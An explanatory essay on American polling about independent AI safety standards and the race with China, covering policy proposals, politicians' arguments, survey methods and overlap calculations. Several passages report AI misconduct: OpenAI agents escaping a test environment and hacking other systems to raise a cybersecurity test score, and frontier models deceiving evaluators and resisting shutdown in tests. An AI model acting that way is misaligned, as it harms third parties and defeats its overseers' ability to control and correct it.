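# Public support for independent AI safety standards and the wish to keep pace with China

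## What voters are being asked to weigh

American voters face two questions about artificial intelligence (AI) that politicians increasingly treat as one. The first is whether companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, should have to meet safety standards that somebody else sets or checks. The second is how much it matters that the United States stays ahead of China in AI. In late September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that a vast majority would require independent safety benchmarks even if development slowed, and that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Whether those answers conflict depends on what a standard would require companies to do, what "ahead" means, and how pollsters ask the questions.

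### What an independent safety standard would require

An independent AI safety standard is a safety requirement that someone other than the developer sets or checks. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have proposed one of several designs. Anthropic would be subject to the rules it proposes and has a commercial interest in what they require, but its proposal is fairly detailed and shows how such a standard could work.

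Before a model (the trained program that runs a chatbot or a coding tool) is released, specialists test whether it can do particular kinds of harm. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would make this testing compulsory in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the system, and AI that automates AI research and so speeds up the other dangers. An outside auditor then reviews the company's own tests and risk reports and publishes a verdict. A public authority can keep a dangerous model off the market or withdraw it. Amodei compares this authority to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety in the United States.

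Such rules would apply to few companies. Under the proposal, which Anthropic summarizes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, they would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

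The word "independent" is ambiguous. An auditor whom the company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic proposes barring evaluators with financial ties to the developer and setting up a system that rates and assigns evaluators, so that companies cannot choose the most lenient one, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Amodei leaves open whether the testers should be civil servants or private firms that the government licenses and inspects. Poll questions that use the word "independent" usually leave respondents to fill in these details themselves.

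Standards can also be mandatory, meaning that the law requires them and there are consequences for a breach, or voluntary, meaning that a company promises to follow them but can drop that promise. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft law that would set mandatory standards. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would require large developers to bring in licensed auditors every six months and give them access to records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to comply. The accord that President Donald Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also calls for outside auditors, but it carries no penalties, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust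 Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) noted.

### The race as officials describe it

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on 23 July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summed it up for the legal site Lawfare as a plan for supremacy in the race with China. According to the plan's introduction, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduced in *Noteworthy* (2025), whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards for the technology and gain the economic and military benefits. The same passage invokes the space race.

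The plan therefore recommends three policies. Washington should remove regulation that slows private companies. It should help them build data centers and the power supply to run them, an area where, according to the plan, China had pulled ahead while American capacity stagnated. It should also sell American systems to allies while enforcing export controls on advanced chips and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies.

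The plan opposes rules it describes as onerous, but it supports some safety work. It calls for research into how models work internally, more capacity for evaluating them, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

The United States can also lead in several different areas. The drafters claimed American leadership in data center construction, computing hardware and models, and they wanted it in the worldwide adoption of American products too. A safety test that delays one model by two months affects the quality of the models available to the public but has little effect on the supply of chips. Two voters who both tell a pollster that the United States must stay ahead may be thinking of quite different areas.

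### How the two aims came to be opposed

The argument that regulation would help China win the AI race first gained force in a dispute over state AI laws. Several state legislatures were writing such laws, and the administration's allies in Congress wanted to stop them. Their first attempt failed on 1 July 2025, three weeks before the Action Plan appeared, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In November, Trump asked Congress to try again, either in the annual defense bill or in a separate one. Without a single federal standard, he wrote, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) quoted his post in December, when Republican leaders gave up on using the defense bill for this purpose.

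Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although only Congress can override those laws, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) pointed out. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In his November post, Trump had objected to having fifty different rulebooks, which is a narrower complaint than objecting to safety testing.

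The administration's position was also less settled than its slogans suggested. In early May, after Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding security holes in software, officials considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its most powerful systems had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the systems were running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went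 rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that the agents had hacked through other systems unnoticed for two months before reaching Hugging Face. OpenAI let three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate, but it dictated the terms and limited them to the one week of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic and Meta also reported smaller incidents.

Fortune (2026) reported that staff from several rival AI companies signed a statement in July asking Washington to support an international effort to "pace" development. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and Axios' comparison with the prisoner's dilemma suggests why. Each laboratory might be safer if all of them slowed, but any one that slowed alone would lose ground to the rest. The same logic applies between countries, which is why China comes up in the safety debate.

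On 12 September Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons to slow the improvement of models. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, then common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not propose halting training. He also argued that safety standards need not conflict with keeping pace with China, because coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up the American lead. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to adopt the evaluators, Elon Musk of xAI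 declared Amodei right, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work.

Trump resisted a slowdown out of concern that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story published in the Los Angeles Times. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and added that "we're leading by a lot", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The second remark can also support a slowdown, since a country with a long lead risks less by delaying.

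The dispute now moves to a new Congress, after Democrats won both chambers in November. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a later bill of hers and Obernolte's, so that it would override only state laws with weaker terms than its own. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

### How a poll measures opinion on this

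A pollster questions a sample, a small group that stands in for the whole public. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as home addresses. Other samples come from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys. Both kinds over-represent some groups because some people answer more readily than others, so pollsters weight the answers. If people under 30 are 20% of adults but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers counts twice.

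Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster can measure. People who sign up for online surveys may be more at ease with computers than other people of the same age and education. That difference could matter a good deal in a poll about AI, and weighting by age and education would not remove it.

Even a perfectly random sample can differ from the true figure by chance. In about 95 samples out of 100, the result falls within the margin of error of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%, that margin is roughly 98 divided by the square root of *n*, in percentage points. It is about 3 points for a thousand respondents and nearly 6 for three hundred, which might be all the Republicans in the same poll. Weighting usually widens the margin, which probably explains most of the difference between the 3.5 points Quinnipiac reported for 1,202 adults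 and the 2.8 given by the simple formula. The margin on the gap between two answers is about twice as large as the margin on one answer, so 52% against 47% in a sample of a thousand could be a tie. The margin of error does not account for a skewed panel or a badly worded question.

The wording matters most for this puzzle. A single-goal question covers one aim by itself. For example, the research institute RAND asked 2,000 Americans in 2025 to rate from 0 to 10 how important it is that the United States be the world leader in AI (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Respondents weren't asked to give anything up for that goal. A trade-off question includes a downside, often with the words "even if", such as whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if development slows. In a forced choice, people must pick one of two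 options, though "not sure" is sometimes allowed.

The three can give very different pictures of the same public, even in a town of 100 voters whose opinions are fixed and who answer every question honestly.

| Voters | Are safety standards important? | Is leading China important? | Standards even if development slows? | Standards or the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 want standards and care little about China | Yes | No | Yes | Standards |
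| 25 want both, standards first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Standards |
| 20 want both, the lead first, but think the country can afford a delay | Yes | Yes | Yes | The lead |
| 10 want both, the lead first, and think any delay helps China | Yes | Yes | No | The lead |
| 15 want the lead and no standards | No | Yes | No | The lead |
| **Result** | **85 yes** | **70 yes** | **75 yes** | **55 to 45 for standards** |

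One newspaper could correctly report that 85% want safety standards, another that 70% want to beat China, a third that three quarters would accept slower progress, and a fourth that the town is closely divided. The result of a trade-off question also depends on the drawback it names. If the pollster replaced "even if development slows" with "even if China takes the lead", support for standards would drop from 75 to 55, because the 20 voters in the third row accept a delay only if the country stays ahead.

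Now suppose that 15 of the 25 voters in the second row were in the third instead. The results for the first three questions would still be 85, 70 and 75, but the forced choice would now favor the lead, 60 to 40. A pollster who asked only the first three questions could not tell the two towns apart.

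## Four views of what the public wants and what should follow

One majority of the public supports independent standards and another wants the country to lead China. Someone who accepts both findings can conclude that Congress should impose standards, that it should leave the companies alone, that the country can have both standards and the lead, or that nobody should infer policy from polls. People in and around Washington hold each of these positions, and some hold more than one. They mostly argue in speeches, interviews and press releases, where they leave out steps, so numbering the premises helps show where each argument could fail.

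### Voters put safety first, and government should follow them

The polling behind this view comes largely from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that, as TIME noted, advocates caution in AI development. The argument below also includes some steps from other researchers.

1. When voters have to choose between mandatory safety standards and another policy, most choose the standards.
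2. Their support crosses party lines and survives changes of wording. Most still want stricter rules when the pollster names falling behind China as a possible price.
3. American policy leans the other way, toward speed and self-regulation.
4. Rules that match what citizens want are more likely to earn trust and compliance, and to last.

So government should make the standards mandatory and accept some loss of speed.

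For the first premise, the AI Policy Institute relies on a June 2026 survey of likely voters. Most of the policy questions were forced choices, with each option paired with what the institute considered the strongest objection to it. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to both no regulation and a ban on more powerful systems, so the institute did not conclude that voters want AI stopped. Two months earlier, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had gone further in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), describing voters as ready for aggressive regulation or outright prohibition and telling lawmakers who side with the industry that public opinion was against them.

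The China clause comes from the polling firm Change Research, where Tom Swartz is head of product. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and the investor and former White House "AI czar" David Sacks have all warned that regulation could make the country lose its lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported that a majority of registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules despite that risk.

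In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) drew on a survey experiment in seven countries and judged the American approach the least consistent with what the public wants, including the American public. They also see a mismatch between short-term incentives to innovate and the public's long-term worries about risk. In their view, governments that want lasting support may need to shift toward safety and strengthen public oversight.

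Lundgren and Tallberg's fourth premise is weaker than it looks, because the experiment measured preferences, not compliance. They link the two by citing earlier research on other subjects, such as Swiss energy policy and international law. Ordinary citizens have to live with an energy policy, but only a few companies would have to comply with frontier AI standards, and their cooperation depends little on whether the public likes the rules. The claim that popular rules last longer is less affected by this difference, because elections can undo a law regardless of who has to obey it.

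A critic can accept every poll result and still reject the conclusion, because voters who know what outcome they want may not know what a law would bring about. A respondent who accepts "falling behind China" may imagine American companies selling fewer subscriptions, while Cruz imagines Chinese surveillance built into the world's software. Responses also depend on the options offered. In the question on regulation versus none, the unregulated option left users responsible for any illegal activity, which is less appealing than the "targeted" safeguards Sacks says he wants.

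The AI Policy Institute has a good answer to the complaint about options. It also asked respondents to choose between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, and they preferred required review by nearly three to one. The voluntary option was close to what Trump ordered that same month. On consequences, the institute argues that inaction can also do harm. Frontier models have deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown in controlled tests, and a failure that engineers can manage today would be intolerable in a system that runs a power grid or a weapon. That gives voters a reason to care about safety, but it doesn't show that they have a realistic idea of what losing the lead would mean.

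### The lead comes first, because China will build the systems anyway

Trump, Sacks and Cruz each make parts of this case, but none of them makes all of it.

1. Chinese companies are close behind and will build the same systems whatever American law requires.
2. The leading country will gain the economic and military power, and its values will shape how the world uses AI.
3. If the United States holds back alone, the dangerous systems still arrive, and Americans have less influence over them.
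4. Mandatory testing and approval would hold American companies back, and the lead is too short to spare the time.
5. Americans want their country to win.

So Washington should not make companies seek approval for frontier models, and should deal with specific harms as evidence of them appears.

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, is the main source of the argument from values. In September 2025 he said that AI was coming "whether you like it or not" and that the question was which nation would win (Senate Commerce Committee, *We Must Do Both*). He argued that a Chinese victory would make AI a tool of surveillance and control. In June 2026 he ranked this concern above the jobs and the trillions of dollars in investment that he also expects the winner to gain (Townhall, 2026).

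Cruz also says that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993, and that the American economy is now more than 50% larger. By his account, the United States regulated the internet lightly in the years between, while Europe required approval in advance. He also credits shale oil and gas, so even by his account internet policy explains only part of the gap. Still, the comparison shows that he fears regulation that requires prior approval. At a Senate hearing described in IAPP's *A view from DC*, he specifically opposed audits, risk assessments and certifications, which are the working parts of an independent standard, because of what they would cost startups and developers.

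Sacks argues mainly that the United States has little time to spare. In January 2026 he said he worried that 1,200 different state AI laws could lose the country the AI race, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). On 8 June he discussed the idea of an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In an interview that Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reported, he said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

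In Ireland on 13 September, Trump accepted that there could be guardrails but said that "whoever wins AI wins", and he suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

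RAND's 2025 survey is the best support for the premise about public opinion. Its researchers concluded that Americans broadly share the administration's aim of winning, and headed their closing section "In Sync—At Least for Now". But they also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership without being more worried about Chinese leadership, which fits the China argument less neatly. The researchers took this to mean that many Americans want to lead because the technology is promising, and that worry about China reflects a broader rivalry. Someone who wants to lead for that reason might want good American AI without thinking that every month counts.

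### Does restraint by one country achieve nothing?

The third premise matters most because it rules out any safety gains. Without it, the lead-first camp would have to weigh those gains against lost time. Sacks said in May 2026, "The real issue is not what the American labs do". He predicted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground* that Chinese models, and others that anyone might train, would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months.

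Two months later, on 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI gave Sacks an example when it released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. The company planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and run. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) pointed out that American regulators have no direct control over such a release. Sacks wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules" if America bogs itself down.

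If the leading country alone delays, it postpones a dangerous ability by the length of the delay or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. Suppose American companies would build a system with such an ability in January and Chinese companies would do so in August, a gap within Sacks's estimate of the lead. If safety requirements delay the Americans by three months, the ability first appears in April, and the American lead shrinks from seven months to four. If they delay the Americans by ten months, the ability first appears in August, in China, and the Americans follow three months later. Even on Sacks's estimate, then, a delay gains some time, but each month gained shortens the American lead by a month.

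Sacks could reply that those are the wrong months to give up. In the same May interview he urged companies to scan their code for hidden weaknesses and patch them before hostile models could find them. Strong American models help with that work, and a three-month delay in building them cuts defenders' head start from seven months to four. This is a serious objection to delaying development, but it applies much less to delaying release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public but gave it to a vetted group of defenders, and a rule that requires testing before general release could allow the same arrangement.

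The arithmetic also depends on Chinese companies keeping to their schedule whatever happens in America. A scholar of international relations and technology disputes this in The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), arguing that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. That would happen if Chinese developers rely on American methods or train their models on the output of American ones. If *L* is the American lead, *d* is the American delay, and *k* is the share of that delay that passes on to China, the remaining lead is *L* − (1 − *k*)*d*. If *k* is zero, as Sacks's argument implies, a three-month delay cuts a seven-month lead to four months. If *k* is one half, the same delay leaves five and a half months, and even a ten-month delay leaves two. If *k* is one, the delay does not shorten the lead.

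Finally, the argument is strong when the harm comes from anyone at all having a capability, as with a downloadable model that can write cyberweapons, but weak for accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's, and a rule that made American companies contain their own agents would reduce that risk whatever Moonshot did. The argument is similarly weak for misuse of American models. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for hacking and surveillance operations, according to The Conversation. Those actors could still switch to a Chinese model if Claude had stricter safeguards, but they would have a worse tool for as long as the American model was better.

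Other critics dispute the claim that regulation is what threatens America's lead. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that China is closing the gap, but not because America has too much regulation. The timing supports him, since Anthropic had proposed giving the government power to block unsafe models only five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, so that power cannot have slowed anyone. But Sacks was mostly warning about the future, and he also had other obstacles in mind, including local bans on data centers.

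His later remarks are harder to fit with the premise. ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that when Amodei called for pacing in September 2026 and Altman agreed, Sacks told them to "go ahead". He argued that they were at the frontier and could slow down without a law, and that doing so would create breathing room for a better conversation about regulation. If every month counts against China, a voluntary delay should matter as much as a compulsory one. Sacks suspects that companies which demand regulation first want rules that protect them from competitors, and he thinks liability for damage already gives them reason to be careful. Someone could accept these arguments against regulation without believing that restraint is useless.

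### Voters want AI developed under rules, so the country need not choose

Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, gave this reading its name in mid-2024. He told TIME that voters do not see stopping AI as an option, but think it is risky to give the industry free rein, and want "some third way". His institute's polling also supports people who would put safety ahead of a lead over China if they had to choose, while his phrase suggests that they may not have to.

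1. Most voters want the United States to stay ahead and also want safety rules at home.
2. Few of them want development to stop, and few want the companies to do as they please.
3. The government has ways to protect the lead that do not involve skipping safety tests. It can restrict exports, stop the theft of models, and seek agreements with rivals.

So it should impose standards at home and defend the lead by those other means.

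Swartz states the first premise in almost these words, since Change Research had also found majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. On the second premise, the center-left think tank Third Way found in *Proceed with Caution* that voters would give up some speed for safety but were not ready to freeze innovation.

The measures in the third premise work in different ways. Export controls are meant to lengthen *L* by slowing China. If tests delay American companies by two months and controls delay Chinese companies by two months, the lead doesn't change. The controls also don't need Beijing's consent, and in 2024 most voters surveyed by the institute said that exporting powerful models to potential adversaries should be illegal. By about two to one, voters in the same survey preferred using America's advantage to enforce testing in every country over using it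 to race for a decisive edge. On this view, the lead is partly a means to safety, so there is less of a trade-off between the two.

An international agreement would require more from China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the campaign group Pause AI wants a treaty that would halt AI development in every signatory country, including China, and argues that China should want such a treaty if its enforcement is adequate.

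The third way's weakness is that nearly everyone claims to support it. Trump said that "we can put guardrails". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that he wanted "some guardrails" but no loss of the American edge, according to AP. Cruz's committee titled its account of his September 2025 remarks "We Must Do Both". Yet the bill he was promoting would let AI companies ask for exemptions from existing rules, while Colson's institute favors mandatory tests. If one slogan covers both, Congress can't use its popularity to decide which to pass. The third way also leaves out the hard case, in which the tests take longer than the American lead allows and the other measures fail. Sacks thinks China is "very unlikely to join a global agreement", and Trump rejects international regulation outright.

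Supporters can answer the charge of vagueness by pointing to the forced choices. Voters who picked required review over voluntary review were choosing between two policies that politicians propose, whereas guardrails like those Johnson mentioned could mean either. Supporters have less evidence for their answer about China. Sacks himself called talks with Beijing worthwhile, if limited, in May 2026, and recalled that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in late 2024 to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems. That understanding shows that the two governments can agree on something, but it required much less of them than slowing their best AI companies would, and it is weak evidence that either would let the other check its compliance.

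### Polls cannot carry this much weight

The remaining camp does not share a policy. It includes survey researchers who want readers to be careful, political scientists who study why people act, and commentators who think AI safety advocates are fooling themselves. Together, their objections form an argument against all the other camps.

1. Answering a pollster costs nothing, and many people have not thought through what they are endorsing.
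2. Answers depend on the wording, and on what respondents picture when they hear "AI".
3. Few people cast their votes on the issue, so politicians can ignore their answers at little risk.

So neither majority amounts to a mandate, for safety standards or for the race.

In *What does the public think about AI*, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in Britain, warn that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and they urge caution in basing strategy on them. Two well-known surveys from 2025 appeared to contradict each other. Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether products and services that use AI do more good than harm, while Pew found far more people concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The newsletter Second Raven then repeated one of the polls with 500 adults and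 interviewed them about their answers. It concluded in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* that people had different kinds of AI in mind, which explained much of the contradiction. Someone thinking of a shopping assistant and someone thinking of a system that replaces workers can give opposite answers without disagreeing.

In *What the public really thinks about AI*, a December 2025 Vox article, Eric Levitz argued that Democratic strategists had misread polls when they concluded that Americans hate AI. The strategists relied partly on how few people expected AI to do the country good, but only about a third expected it to do harm. Levitz thought Americans were uneasy and ambivalent, and noted that most also wanted the country to have the most advanced AI.

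Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wrote in May 2026 that Americans outside the technology world "really don't care about AI yet", in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026). He compares AI to social media, which Americans have disliked for ten years without, in his view, any meaningful political action. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, a quarter of registered voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and left it out of their top two issues, according to the magazine's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

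Campaigning may not close that gap. In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht questions the common expectation among AI policy advocates that as the issue grows more prominent, politicians will take an interest and then follow public opinion. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, a working paper, gives his doubts some experimental support. It reports that showing people competing political messages about the economic effects of AI and automation moved their opinions on policy in the expected direction but made them less willing to take political action. Advocates could therefore persuade people on policy and end up with fewer of them signing petitions.

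In response, the AI Policy Institute can point out that it asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and that although the wording changed the size of the majority, oversight won each time by at least five to two. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes blocking state AI laws, found in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that Americans say they would vote against candidates over AI. Blue Rose Research, whose survey Hall cites to show that AI ranks low among issues, has also found that the issue is gaining importance quickly, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

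The skeptics' replies to these points vary in strength. One advocacy organization wrote all eight questions, so an independent pollster's wording would be a harder test. Respondents give up nothing by promising to vote against a candidate, as with any other survey answer. Polls have also found that almost half of American adults favor banning factory farming, yet many of them still eat factory-farmed meat. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because a ban on factory farming would change what people eat and pay, whereas most voters would not notice if an AI company had to pass a test before releasing a model. They therefore have less reason to abandon their stated view when a law is actually proposed.

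Hall says he would change his mind about the politics if unemployment moved by about two percentage points and people blamed AI, which he expects would cause a real backlash. The Argument's data director, Lakshya Jain, compared the situation to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls beforehand showed that ending *Roe* was unpopular but gave little indication of how much it would hurt Republicans. A colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that only a crisis would give AI the same political weight. If so, a government that waits for voters to insist on safety standards will probably write them too late to prevent that crisis.

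### Where the four part

This disagreement is partly about what a government owes its citizens. Lundgren and Tallberg think policy should move toward what people want. Trump and Cruz see a race that the country cannot run again if it loses, which would be a reason to keep their policies even if a clear majority opposed them. No survey can settle that question. Four other disagreements are about facts.

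Colson's reading describes a typical voter only if most people who want standards also want the lead. If the two majorities are largely different people, his third way is a compromise between two groups, and many voters may not want it.

The safety-first argument depends on how people rank the two goals when they cannot have both. It fails if support for standards collapses when they would give China the lead, rather than just slow progress. It also depends on how strongly people feel, because politicians might reasonably fear a minority that cares intensely about beating China more than a majority that mildly prefers standards. Hall objects that hardly anyone on either side may care enough to change their vote.

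The last disagreement is about AI companies and China, subjects on which voters have no special knowledge. Sacks assumes that standards would use up a large part of a short lead, in which case voters who want both safety and the lead would have to give up some of one. Astral Codex Ten puts the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1 to 2%. If that is right, the forced choice between safety and the lead greatly overstates the sacrifice the country would have to make.

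## Whether the same people hold both views

If 86% of a group hold one view and 69% hold another, some people must hold both, because the two shares add up to more than 100%. The totals that pollsters publish for each question are therefore enough for a first test of Colson's "third way".

### What the pollsters asked

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, finishing two days before Trump and the technology companies signed their accord. It found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. On a question that didn't mention slower development, 91% called it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who called it very important. Mentioning slower development seems to have reduced support by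 only about five points, though "guardrails" is also a vaguer word than "standards". The poll also found that 81% put safety ahead of innovation.

The pollster also offered four options for the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The Egyptian outlet El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one. Since 86% backed standards but only 77% chose to stop or slow down, at least 9% of respondents wanted standards without asking for a slowdown. They would presumably accept a delay but do not see it as the purpose of the standards.

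The figure for the China question was 69%, but news outlets paraphrased the question differently. Claims Journal wrote of the importance of staying ahead of China, while El Balad wrote of continuing to compete with China in developing AI. Someone content with a close second place could agree with El Balad's version but not Claims Journal's. The cautious reading is that 69% want the United States to keep competing, and that an unknown share of them insist that it stay ahead.

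Gallup had asked a similar pair of questions in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on American competitiveness in AI and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate support for rules. Respondents were asked to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, though the question did not name China.

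Gallup's option was to *maintain* rules, and the survey did not explore which ones. A respondent could choose it out of a dislike of deregulation without wanting anything new. For independent standards, another of Gallup's results is more useful: 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to do it. (Respondents could evidently pick more than one.)

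Gallup and the think tank surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) summarizes the results on AI use, trust, training and the economy, but gives no new figures on the choice between safety rules and speed or on an American advantage. The 2025 numbers aren't a reliable guide to opinion in late 2026, because the share of people who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI had since risen from 60% to 68%, and optimism about AI's effect on jobs and the economy had fallen. But Gallup had already found that four in five Americans favored safety rules a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that majority isn't just a reaction to the break-in.

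CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's call for pacing. The margin of error was 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans thought the country needed to develop AI to be competitive, and to do so faster than China. Respondents also wanted development to slow down, and more of them wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Very few wanted to stop development completely.

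That last result may not conflict with the 30% who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll a week later, because the two polls offered different options. CBS described stopping AI altogether, while Quinnipiac described pausing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Many people could support such a pause but oppose stopping AI completely.

### The smallest possible overlap

At least 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents both supported required standards and thought it important to compete with China. In total, 69% thought it important to compete, and 14% did not support required standards. Even if that entire 14% thought it important to compete, the other 55% who thought so would still have supported standards.

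If *a* percent give one answer and *b* percent give another, at least *a* + *b* − 100 percent give both. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller group, so here it is at most 69%. If the two answers were independent, the overlap would be the product of the two shares, 0.86 × 0.69, or about 59%.

| Answers combined | Smallest overlap | If the answers are unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
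| Quinnipiac 2026: require standards (86%) and compete with China (69%) | 55% | 59% | 69% |
| Quinnipiac 2026: safety before innovation (81%) and compete with China (69%) | 50% | 56% | 69% |
| Quinnipiac 2026: stop or slow down (77%) and compete with China (69%) | 46% | 53% | 69% |
| Gallup 2025: keep rules (80%) and have a US advantage (79%) | 59% | 63% | 79% |
| Gallup 2025: independent experts test (72%) and have a US advantage (79%) | 51% | 57% | 72% |

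The calculation assumes that the pollster asked every respondent both questions. Pollsters sometimes ask each question of a different random half of the sample. The floor would then still be a fair estimate for the public, with a wider margin of error, because each half resembles the whole. It would not be valid if one question had gone only to a particular group, such as people who had already heard about the race with China. Respondents with no opinion don't make the floor invalid, because the calculation already counts them as not holding the view.

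Sampling error doesn't change these floors much. Quinnipiac's margin was 3.5 points, so its floor would drop from 55% to 48% if both of its figures were too high by the full margin, which is unlikely. Quinnipiac and Gallup could replace the floors with exact counts by cross-tabulating the answers in the data they already have.

The overlap between the two views is too large for them to split along party lines, with Democrats wanting standards and Republicans wanting to beat China. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats, and 79% each of Republicans and independents, favored keeping the rules. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80% said regulation should give priority to protecting the public rather than promoting innovation, including 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). In Quinnipiac's poll,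 86% of respondents backed standards. If 30 of every 100 respondents were Republicans, then even if all 14 people who did not back standards were Republicans, 16 of the 30 Republicans did.

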